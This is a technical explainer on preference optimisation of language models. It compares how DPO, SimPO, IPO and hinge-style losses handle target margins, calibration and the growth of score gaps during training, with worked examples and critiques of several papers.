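# Margin and number of negatives in preference optimisation of language models

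## What does preference optimisation do with a chosen and a rejected response?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods that train a language model on pairs of responses, making the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually apply preference optimisation after pre-training on large amounts of text and after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes supervised fine-tuning as mostly teaching format, and the preference stage as mostly teaching style and tastes that are hard to quantify.

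The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Zephyr, an open chat model from October 2023, made it popular. According to the web edition of Lambert's book, the developers of Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant.

### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

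Each item of preference data consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, where w and l stand for "winner" and "loser". The rejected response is also called the "negative". It is only the worse of the two responses, and may still be a decent answer.

The preference label can come from people or from another model. For some of their data, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with a small ranking model, and used the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Either way, the dataset usually records only which response was preferred. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that most public datasets use a single rater or release only the majority choice, so a narrow preference looks the same as a strong one.

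To learn from verdicts one needs a model of how they come about. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, a number for how good it is, and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the difference:

p(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, describe an equivalent model in which random Gumbel noise is added to each reward and the response with the higher total is preferred. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

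### From rewards to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard recipe had two steps. Developers first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-reward text. The second step maximised

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model (a frozen copy from before preference training), and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it. The factor β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and because without it the model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

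This objective has an exact solution. After dividing by β and rearranging, the quantity to minimise is the divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on π. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaling constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, so the formula alone is not much use for training.

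Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that one can read off the two models. Write the score of a response as s(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), that is, how much its log-probability has risen since training began, and write the score gap as Δ = s(y_w) − s(y_l). The probability that the chosen response wins is then σ(βΔ), and fitting the verdicts by maximum likelihood means minimising

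L = −log σ(βΔ)

averaged over the dataset. That is the whole DPO loss. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training, and in code it takes about four lines.

The argument assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the verdicts correctly, which Amini and colleagues call a strong assumption. It also describes the optimum, and a training run on finite data may stop well short of that or move toward a different solution.

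### Reading the gradient

The gradient shows what one training step does. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and the reference model is frozen, so its terms vanish on differentiation:

∇L = −β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front, β · σ(−βΔ), sets the strength. Its second part, σ(−βΔ), is the gradient weight. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability that the current model, read as a Bradley-Terry model, gives to the rejected response being the better one. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore add little to the update, while pairs in the wrong order add much more. The reference model affects only this weight, not the direction. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without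 the weight and found that the language model could degenerate.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has two scores of 0, Δ = 0 and a gradient weight of 0.5, however obvious or doubtful the preference is. If a pair's chosen response later has a score of +5 and its rejected response a score of −5, then Δ = 10. With β = 0.1, βΔ = 1 and the weight is σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, about half its initial value.

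| Score gap Δ | βΔ (β = 0.1) | Loss | Gradient weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A score of +5 means the response has become e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as it was under the reference model. But a 200-token response reaches that score if each token becomes about 2.5% more probable on average, which is a small change at each token. This is why a small β such as 0.1 makes sense when scores are summed over whole responses.

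The loss depends only on Δ, so scores of +5 and −5 give the same loss as scores of −3 and −13, even though the chosen response has lost probability in the second case. Lambert says that in practice both responses commonly lose probability, and the rejected one loses more.

### SimPO's score, and why its β is on another scale

Meng and colleagues changed the score. In SimPO it is the average log-probability per token,

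s(y) = (1/|y|) · log π(y|x)

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens. No reference model appears. (SimPO's loss also subtracts a constant, the target margin, from βΔ.) Their reason was a mismatch in DPO between what training compares and what drives generation. A model writes from its own probabilities, without consulting any reference model, and after DPO training only about half of the training pairs had the chosen response ahead by average log-probability. The division by length matters a good deal too. When Meng and colleagues removed it, the trained model wrote long, repetitive text, and its win rate on their main benchmark fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one setting.

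SimPO's gradient has the same form as DPO's, except that each response's term is divided by the number of tokens in the response. In DPO, a longer response contributes more tokens and so produces a larger update.

Meng and colleagues searched values of β from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO, and used 2 to 2.5 for SimPO, with 10 in one later run. SimPO's larger values don't imply a proportionally larger effect on the loss, because DPO multiplies β by the gap in summed log-probability, while SimPO multiplies it by the per-token gap. If both responses in the pair above are 200 tokens long, a change of 10 in the summed gap is a change of 0.05 in the per-token gap. DPO with β = 0.1 turns this into a change of 1 inside the loss. SimPO with β = 2 turns it into 0.1, and would need β = 20 to match DPO. With 50-token responses, SimPO would need only β = 5, so the conversion between the two scales depends on response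 length.

Unlike DPO's gap, SimPO's is not zero before training. If the model initially gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.1 per token and the rejected response −0.9, then with β = 2, βΔ starts at −0.4 and the gradient weight at 0.60, before any target margin. Another pair may start with βΔ at 0.4. In DPO, β both scales the gap and controls the penalty for moving away from the reference model, whereas in SimPO it only scales the gap.

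### Three quantities called "margin"

The word "margin" causes real confusion in this literature, because researchers use it for three different quantities.

The score gap Δ is measured on the model during training, and it changes at every step. Chen and colleagues call β times this gap the "reward margin", a name also used in many training logs.

The target margin γ is a constant that the developer picks and the loss subtracts from βΔ, so a pair needs a larger gap before it stops having much effect on training. Meng and colleagues call it the "target reward margin". The margin is γ/β in units of the score.

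The rating gap is the difference in quality between the two responses according to people or a reward model. It is part of the data, so it doesn't change during training. Lambert uses "margin" in this sense when describing REBEL, a method that uses the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses in training.

Suppose raters give two summaries 6 and 4 points, a rating gap of 2. The score gap is 0 at the start of DPO training and might later reach 10. If the developer sets γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the target margin corresponds to a score gap of 5. The rating gap, the score gap and the target margin don't determine one another. A developer can choose to link them, as Amini and colleagues do in their variant of DPO, where the target margin (their "offset") grows with the rating gap.

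### On-policy and off-policy responses

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. A response is on-policy if the current model wrote it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person, or an older version of the same model.

The derivation above leaves open where the responses should come from. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the developer samples both responses from the reference model and then collects verdicts, so the data are on-policy when training begins and become off-policy as the model changes. But developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses, so that the reference model is at least close to the text in the data.

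Meng and colleagues used two set-ups, "Base" and "Instruct". Base uses UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Instruct takes the prompts from UltraFeedback but generates new responses with the model about to be trained, in a single pass, which makes it nearly on-policy. Methods such as online DPO go further by sampling fresh responses throughout training.

Researchers have not settled how much it matters whether the responses come from the model being trained. Lambert reports that work around Tülu 3, in late 2024, showed that at least some of them need to, so that training acts on the kind of text the model writes. But the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 (2025) used only off-policy data, with chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected responses from one with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than their origin.

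### How researchers measure the result

Four measures come up again and again:

- Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2: how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 instructions, with a regression predicting the result as if lengths were equal. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues describe it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024).
- MT-Bench: the average grade from 1 to 10 that a language-model judge gives on 80 two-turn questions, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.
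- IFEval: the share of instructions such as "write in more than 400 words" that a model follows, with a program as checker and 541 prompts, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*.
- Ranking accuracy: the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the negative, as Chen and colleagues define it.

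I̶n̶stead of treating these as interchangeable, it helps to know their weak points.

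## What changes when the loss demands a minimum gap?

In plain DPO, the gradient weight of a pair is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores, and it declines smoothly as the chosen response pulls ahead. A target margin γ moves that curve. The loss becomes

L = −log σ(βΔ − γ)

and the weight reaches 0.5 only when βΔ has grown to γ.

Meta used a term of this kind for Llama 2 in 2023, in the loss for the reward model rather than the language model. Raters marked how much better the preferred response was on a four-step scale, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward difference, giving −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), where m was 3, 2, 1 or 0, from the highest grade to the lowest. A conservative version used a third of those values. Meta found that the margin helped most on pairs whose responses differed clearly. It removed the term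 for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk as it collected more data.

SimPO keeps the subtraction, but Meng and colleagues use one constant γ for every pair. They include it because a larger margin between two classes usually helps a classifier on new examples. They also point out that statisticians call such a term "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models, where a team playing at home gets a fixed bonus. In SimPO the bonus always goes to the rejected response, so the chosen response has to overcome it.

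### The gradient weight shifts by γ/β

With a margin, the gradient weight is σ(γ − βΔ), which shifts the whole curve right by γ/β. For β = 2 and γ = 1, which are typical values for SimPO, the shift is 0.5. Two responses with equal scores then have a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the weight falls to 0.1 at a score gap of 1.60 instead of 1.10.

| Score gap Δ | Weight, γ = 0 | Weight, γ = 1 | Ratio |
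| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 1.60 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

The ratios are more informative than the weights. Adam, the optimiser that Meng and colleagues use, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so multiplying every gradient by the same number changes training very little. But the margin also changes how the pairs share the update. A pair in the wrong order by 0.5 gains about 20% in weight, while a pair in the right order by 1.60 gains about 150%. Compared with plain training, a margin therefore shifts more of the update to pairs that the model already orders correctly. The rise from 0.5 to 0.73 alone does not show this shift.

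The ratio levels off at e^γ, here 2.72, because σ(γ − βΔ) is close to e^γ · e^(−βΔ) once the gap is large. For pairs that the model already separates widely, the margin therefore only multiplies the weights by nearly the same factor. But a gap of 1.60 is very large for SimPO. Its score is an average per token, so this gap means that the chosen response's tokens are typically about five times as probable as the negative's. At smaller gaps the ratio varies from pair to pair, so the margin also changes the pairs' relative weights.

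### What a margin does to calibration

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B many times and prefer A in 75% of the comparisons. Write u for β times the score gap between A and B. In three quarters of the data A is the chosen response, and in the remaining quarter B is, so the average loss is

0.75 · [−log σ(u − γ)] + 0.25 · [−log σ(−u − γ)]

The margin counts against whichever response the annotator picked. Setting the derivative to zero gives

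0.75 · σ(γ − u) = 0.25 · σ(γ + u)

Without a margin, the solution is u = log 3 = 1.10. Read as a Bradley-Terry model, the trained model then gives A a σ(1.10) = 75% chance of being preferred, which matches the annotators' split. With γ = 1, the solution is u = 1.78, which corresponds to 86%, so the model overstates how often people prefer A.

| γ | Fitted βΔ | Implied preference for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
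| 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 1.27 | 78% |
| 1.0 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 2.32 | 91% |
| 3.0 | 3.70 | 98% |

The margin doesn't change the order of the two responses. For any γ, an even split still gives u = 0, and the response preferred by the majority still ranks higher, however small the majority. But the margin increases u by a larger proportion for close preferences than for clear ones. With γ = 1, u rises by about 80% for a 60% preference, from 0.41 to 0.73 (an implied 68%), and by about 40% for a 90% preference, from 2.20 to 3.10 (an implied 96%). A model trained with a margin can therefore rank responses perfectly and still be a poor guide to how strongly people prefer one to another.

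Most datasets have a single verdict per pair, so no pair in them can have a 75% split. The calculation still applies to a group of similar pairs that the model treats alike, such as pairs of correct answers where annotators prefer the shorter one 75% of the time.

In DPO, βΔ stands for a difference in reward, so a fitted value of 1.78 where the verdicts support 1.10 means that the model has moved further from the reference model than the original objective would justify.

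### SimPO's sweep

Meng and colleagues trained models with different values of the minimum gap γ and measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Ranking accuracy rose with γ, but the win rate rose at first and then fell. As γ grew, the learned gaps and the log-probabilities of the chosen responses both became more spread out, and those log-probabilities fell on average.

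So a model can get better at telling good responses from bad ones while getting worse at writing good ones. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, which they leave to future work. The calibration example is consistent with this, but it concerns the probability that one response beats another. Text quality depends on the probability of each next token, and the example doesn't show how much those probabilities can be overstated before the text gets worse.

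How much a margin is worth varied a great deal between models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

For Mistral-Base, the margin accounts for 4.7 of the 6.4 points by which SimPO beats DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions with a language model as judge, removing the margin lowered that model's score by 4.9 points, from 16.6% to 11.7%. For Mistral-Instruct, the margin added 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.4 points for this model's raw win rate, so the effect may well be noise.

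The γ values selected for the two models differ accordingly. The fifth column below expresses the margin as how many times more probable the chosen response's tokens must typically be than the negative's for the weight to fall to 0.5.

| Model | β | γ | γ/β | Token ratio | Weight at equal scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.57 |
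| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, new labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.95 |

The search for the first four rows ran from γ = 0.3 to γ = 1.6. Mistral-Instruct worked best at the lowest value, so its best margin may be smaller still. The best margins for the two Instruct models in that search were far apart, so there is no obvious pattern by model type.

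For the last row, Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama 3 data with a stronger reward model. This row has the largest γ in the table but a smaller margin in units of the score than the row above it, so γ means little without β. The win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7% between these two rows, but the labels, β and γ all changed together, so one can't tell how much of the rise came from the margin.

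### The margin already inside DPO

Meng and colleagues also added a constant γ to DPO, but it didn't help. The win rate went from 15.1% to 15.2% for Mistral-Base and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% for Mistral-Instruct. They think this is because DPO already has a margin.

To see it, write G = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) for the model's own log-probability gap on a pair, and G_ref for the reference model's gap on the same pair. DPO's score gap is the difference between the two, Δ = G − G_ref, so its loss is

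L = −log σ(βG − βG_ref)

and βG_ref stands exactly where SimPO has γ. Nobody chooses this margin. It differs from pair to pair, and it is negative wherever the reference model gives the negative more probability than the chosen response.

If G_ref = −20 and β = 0.1, the weight starts at the usual 0.5 and falls to 0.27 by the time G has risen to −10, although the model still gives the negative about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen response. With G_ref = +20, the weight falls to 0.27 when G reaches 30. DPO therefore weights widening a gap that was already right as heavily as narrowing one that was wrong.

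In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho analyses this with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the gap passes the margin. The new model must keep the responses at least as far apart as the reference model does if the reference orders the pair correctly, but only needs to do no worse if the reference orders it wrongly. Cho concludes that DPO learns mostly from pairs the reference already gets right, and suggests that even the original DPO loss is very close to zero at the start. But DPO's logistic loss starts at 0.69 on every pair, whether or not the order is right, so this suggestion doesn't carry over from the hinge loss. Cho's point holds later in training, when the weight on a wrongly ordered pair may fade before the order has changed.

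#### Is DPO still equivalent to reinforcement learning?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a larger argument on the same term. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-step recipe that DPO's derivation starts from. By its exact solution, the best model's gap on a pair is

G* = G_ref + (r_w − r_l)/β

If G_ref is negative enough, G* is negative too. The best model under the KL penalty then gives the worse response more probability, because moving further from the reference would increase the penalty by more than it increases the reward. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if this never happens, which requires G_ref > −(r_w − r_l)/β on every pair. Where the condition fails, they say, DPO optimises for an advantage over the reference model instead of agreement with human preferences. It can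 then get stuck in what they call an undesirable solution space, where G is above G_ref but still below zero.

I̶n one respect this goes too far.

If the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, the calibration example with γ = 0 shows that the loss is lowest where βΔ equals the reward difference, which is the point G = G*, whatever the sign of G*. DPO and RLHF then have the same optimum, even on pairs where that optimum ranks the worse response first. Yang and colleagues prove that the two differ by counting each pair in one direction only, as if the preference were certain. A larger gap then always lowers DPO's loss, but this is equally true of pairs that satisfy their condition. They acknowledge in an appendix that the central substitution in DPO's derivation is valid for either sign. Their criticism is still fair when applied to the shared optimum and to the gradient, which weakens as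 training corrects a wrongly ordered pair.

They found that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward term (r_w − r_l)/β averaged only 0.20. That average implies a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a chosen response with that advantage wins 50.5% of the time, so the reward model's scale probably doesn't match the Bradley-Terry model. Correcting the scale would still leave most of the failing pairs unfixed. If every chosen response won 75% of comparisons, the reward term would be 11, and about 37% of all pairs would still fail, assuming the gaps are roughly normal.

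A more serious qualification is that G_ref depends on response length. It compares log-probabilities summed over whole responses, and longer responses have lower sums. If the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the negative, at −0.5 per token, the extra tokens alone lower G_ref by 25. Many negative reference gaps may therefore reflect length more than what the reference model would tend to write.

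#### The proposed remedy

Yang and colleagues' remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a term to the RLHF objective that favours a positive G. After an approximation, this leads to the DPO loss with an extra margin of

γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

subtracted inside it. The margin is larger for responses that the reference model finds improbable. They prove that a large enough γ makes G positive on every training pair at the optimum.

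The formula is hard to take literally. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −1 has a probability of e^(−200), whose reciprocal is about 10^87. At the reported setting of γ = 0.25, the margin would be so large that every pair would have a gradient weight of 1. If π_ref instead stood for a typical per-token probability, the margin would be a sensible 1.4 or so, so the experiments may have used something like that.

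They also derive a stricter version that requires G to exceed a fixed minimum. In this version, the total margin on G is roughly the larger of G_ref and that minimum, so the margin can't be negative. They report no experiments with the stricter version.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6%, SimPO 30.0% and DPO 28.9%. CPO's 90% interval there overlaps SimPO's but not DPO's. These figures aren't comparable with those of Meng and colleagues, because the same Llama model before preference training scores 13.5% on AlpacaEval 2 in one paper and 26.0% in the other.

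A bad reference model provides a better test of the idea. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. DPO's win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The difference is large and in the direction they predicted.

Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They raised every negative G_ref to zero in otherwise unchanged DPO, which removes the negative margins directly. This scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO with the same judge, so removing negative margins isn't enough to explain CPO's performance. Generally larger margins might be part of the reason, but a constant γ did not help DPO in Meng and colleagues' runs. Those runs used Mistral models and the same margin for every pair, and either could explain the difference.

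### Is a margin necessary?

Mohri and Zhong (2026) claim in *Mind the Gap* that without a margin, lowering the loss is not guaranteed to improve the ranking at all.

Their starting point is that training minimises a smooth loss, while the goal is to put responses in the right order. Call the share of pairs in the wrong order the ranking error. A loss is consistent for a class of models if bringing it close to the lowest value that the class can reach also forces the ranking error close to its own lowest value. Formally, there must be a non-decreasing function Γ with Γ(0) = 0 such that

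excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss)

for every model in the class and every distribution of data. "Excess" means the amount above the best in the class. (The full statement has correction terms, which vanish in the example below.)

#### The counterexample

Mohri and Zhong assume that, for any given pair, some model in the class orders it correctly, and that the class includes a model that gives every response the same score. They also assume a property they call equicontinuity, which means that for any small number ε, there are two different responses whose scores differ by at most ε under every model in the class. They have near-synonyms in mind, such as "The film starts at eight" and "The movie starts at eight".

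Suppose the data consist of this one pair, with the same response always preferred, and take β = 1 and ε = 0.01. The best possible loss is at least log(1 + e^(−0.01)) = 0.688. The model with equal scores has a loss of 0.693, which is at most 0.005 worse, but its ranking error is 100% because Mohri and Zhong count a tie as an error. A tiny gap in the wrong direction would have the same effect. As ε shrinks, the excess loss goes to zero while the ranking error stays at 100%. So Γ(0) can't be 0, and the bound only guarantees that the error is at most 100%.

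#### The bound with a margin

If every model in the class separated every pair by at least γ/β, the problem would disappear, and the excess ranking error would be at most the excess loss divided by γ. But Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that an ordinary neural network can't meet this requirement. If its preference between two responses reverses as the prompt varies continuously, the gap has to pass through zero.

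They therefore put the margin into the loss, as SimPO does. A pair in the wrong order then has a loss of at least log(1 + e^γ), so the ranking error can't exceed the average loss divided by that number. From this they derive

excess ranking error ≤ (excess margin loss) / log(1 + e^γ) + A_γ

where A_γ, the approximation gap, is the price of a margin that the models can't fully achieve. In the simplest case it is the lowest attainable margin loss divided by log(1 + e^γ), minus the lowest attainable ranking error. For γ = 1 the divisor is 1.31, and for γ = 0 it is 0.69.

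This doesn't show that a margin is necessary. With γ = 1, the best possible loss on the near-synonymous pair is at least 1.306 and the tied model's loss is 1.313, so the excess is 0.007 and the ranking error is still 100%. The counterexample works for any continuous loss that never increases with the gap, and subtracting γ preserves both properties. The bound still holds because A_γ is about 0.994 for this pair, so it only limits the error to 100%. The bound also holds with γ = 0, so plain DPO has a guarantee of the same form with a different divisor.

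#### How much rests on the worst case

The counterexample depends on a dataset that contains only one nearly inseparable pair. If such pairs make up 1% of a dataset, they can add at most one percentage point to the ranking error. Few users would notice which of two near-synonyms ranked first.

It also depends on a limit to what the models can do. Mohri and Zhong themselves prove that plain DPO is consistent on a finite set of pairs if the verdicts are certain and the network can order all the pairs correctly and scale its outputs up freely. Each pair in the wrong order has a loss of at least 0.69, so once the total loss over the dataset is below that, every pair is in the right order. Free scaling also contradicts the premise of the counterexample, because a model that can separate two responses at all can then separate them by any amount. Real training runs fall between these two cases.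 Their outputs have no hard limit, but the training setup can restrict how far the scores move, as it does when Meng and colleagues train for a single pass over the data with a small learning rate.

#### The formula for the best margin

To find the best γ, Mohri and Zhong suppose that no model in the class can produce a score gap larger than K. A larger margin increases the divisor in the bound, which helps. But as the margin approaches K, even correctly ordered pairs have a loss that training can't remove. Balancing the two, with approximations that assume a large margin, gives

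γ/β ≈ K + (1/β) · log(ε/(βK))

where ε is now the excess margin loss that remains after training. With β = 1, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the best margin is about 5.4. For language models, whose outputs are practically unbounded, they recommend setting γ "as large as optimization stability permits".

The derivation holds ε fixed while γ changes, which is its weak point. A larger margin leaves more loss to remove, so the same amount of training will probably end with a larger ε. For example, a model with βΔ = 2 on every pair makes no ranking errors. Dividing its average loss by log(1 + e^γ) gives an upper limit on its error rate of 18% for γ = 0, 24% for γ = 1 and 43% for γ = 3, so its guarantee gets worse as the margin grows. A larger γ improves the guarantee only if training also increases the gaps enough.

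In SimPO's sweep, ranking accuracy kept rising with γ, which is consistent with the recommendation, but the win rate did not. The theory doesn't cover win rate, which depends on the quality of new responses, because the bound concerns the order of given ones. Stability doesn't seem to have set the limit in practice either, since Mistral-Instruct did best with the smallest γ in the search, at a setting where much larger margins worked for other models.

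Mohri and Zhong's own experiments used a moderate margin too. For their SimPO baseline they picked γ = 0.7 with β = 1 by grid search on held-out data. On UltraFeedback with a Llama 3 model, this baseline ordered 78.0% of clearly different pairs correctly, against 76.6% for DPO, and 72.2% against 71.6% of pairs with similar responses. SimPO also uses a different score from DPO, so the margin may account for only part of even these small gains. (Their preferred method makes the margin depend on how different the two responses are.)

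## Does the gap ever stop growing?

Under DPO and SimPO, the gradient weight of a pair is always above zero, so each training step widens the score gap, however wide it already is. With a different loss, the gap settles if the gradient weight falls to zero at some finite gap, and it returns there after a disturbance only if the weight becomes negative beyond that point.

### DPO's gap grows with the logarithm of training time

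Take a single pair, and suppose that training can move the scores of its two responses freely. Gradient descent on the DPO loss then widens the gap at the rate

dΔ/dt = β · σ(−βΔ) = β / (1 + e^(βΔ))

where t is training time in units that absorb the learning rate. Substituting u = e^(βΔ) gives du/dt = β²u/(1 + u), which integrates to

u + log u = β²t + C

with C = 1 if the gap starts at 0. Once u is large, log u hardly matters, so u ≈ β²t and

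Δ ≈ (1/β) · log(β²t)

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives this growth law. With β = 0.1, each tenfold increase in training eventually adds log(10)/0.1 ≈ 23 to the gap. The growth becomes very slow, but the gap has no upper limit.

The KL penalty in DPO's derivation does not limit the gap if annotators always prefer A to B. At the optimum, βΔ equals the reward difference, and the Bradley-Terry model can fit unanimous verdicts only with an infinite difference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the best DPO model then gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. With one verdict per pair, every preference looks unanimous. Even with three verdicts, all three will favour A about half the time if 80% of annotators would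 prefer it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think the older two-step method is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

The name "target margin" suggests a gap at which training stops, but a constant γ doesn't have that effect. It only shifts the gradient weight by γ/β, so the push is still positive at every gap. Late in training the solution is

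Δ ≈ (1/β) · (log(β²t) + γ)

so the margin adds γ/β to the gap, as much as training e^γ times longer would. For γ = 1 that is 2.7 times longer. The margin delays the slowdown, and the gap then grows past the target.

Real runs do end, of course. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, treats a pair as finished once β · σ(−βΔ) falls below a tolerance c, which stands for gradient noise, a declining learning rate and a limited number of steps, all lumped together. Solving for the gap gives

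Δ_stop = (1/β) · log(β/c − 1)

for β > 2c. From runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and plain gradient descent, Kruzhilov estimated c at about 0.0006. With β = 0.1, that would put the halt at a gap of about 51, and a target margin would raise it by γ/β. This limit comes from the training run rather than the loss, so a longer or less noisy run would move it.

### Losses with a finite target

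IPO (identity preference optimisation), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy, minimises

(Δ − 1/(2τ))²

where τ, like β in DPO, sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The loss is lowest at Δ = 1/(2τ), and beyond that point the push reverses. Xu and colleagues multiply the loss by τ², which changes only the speed, and obtain

dΔ/dt = τ − 2τ²Δ, so Δ(t) = (1/(2τ)) · (1 − e^(−2τ²t))

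for a gap that starts at 0. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5. At that gap DPO with β = 0.1 still has a gradient weight of 0.38, so IPO stops where DPO has hardly begun to slow down.

IPO has a finite target because its objective differs from DPO's. If p is the probability that a response wins a comparison, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), minus the KL penalty. The log-odds are infinite when a win is certain. IPO maximises p itself, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.01 to IPO's objective, the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. The first increase adds 0.70 to the log-odds, and the second adds 0.04.

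Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the DPO and IPO losses on a toy problem with three possible responses and one preference judgement for each pair, but did not test them on language models. At every τ they tried, DPO converged to always choosing the response that won both its comparisons. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when τ was large.

A fixed target can leave pairs in the wrong order. As Chen and colleagues point out, training moves the model's own log-probability gap toward the reference model's gap plus 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, a pair with a reference gap of −20 ends at −15, which is still in the wrong order. Yang and colleagues measured the reference gaps of a Llama 3 model. If those gaps are roughly normally distributed, a target of 5 would leave about 41% of that model's pairs in the wrong order.

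With a hinge loss, the push to widen the gap stops more abruptly. SLiC-HF, a 2023 method from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, uses max(0, m − G), where G is the model's own log-probability gap and m is the margin. The push is constant until G reaches m, and zero afterwards. Updates from other pairs can still carry the gap past m, and the loss doesn't resist them as IPO would. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) multiplies a hinge by a sigmoid, so this term's push fades as the gap approaches m = 1.5 and is zero beyond it. But the full loss also keeps rewarding a higher probability for the chosen response, so the gap can still grow.

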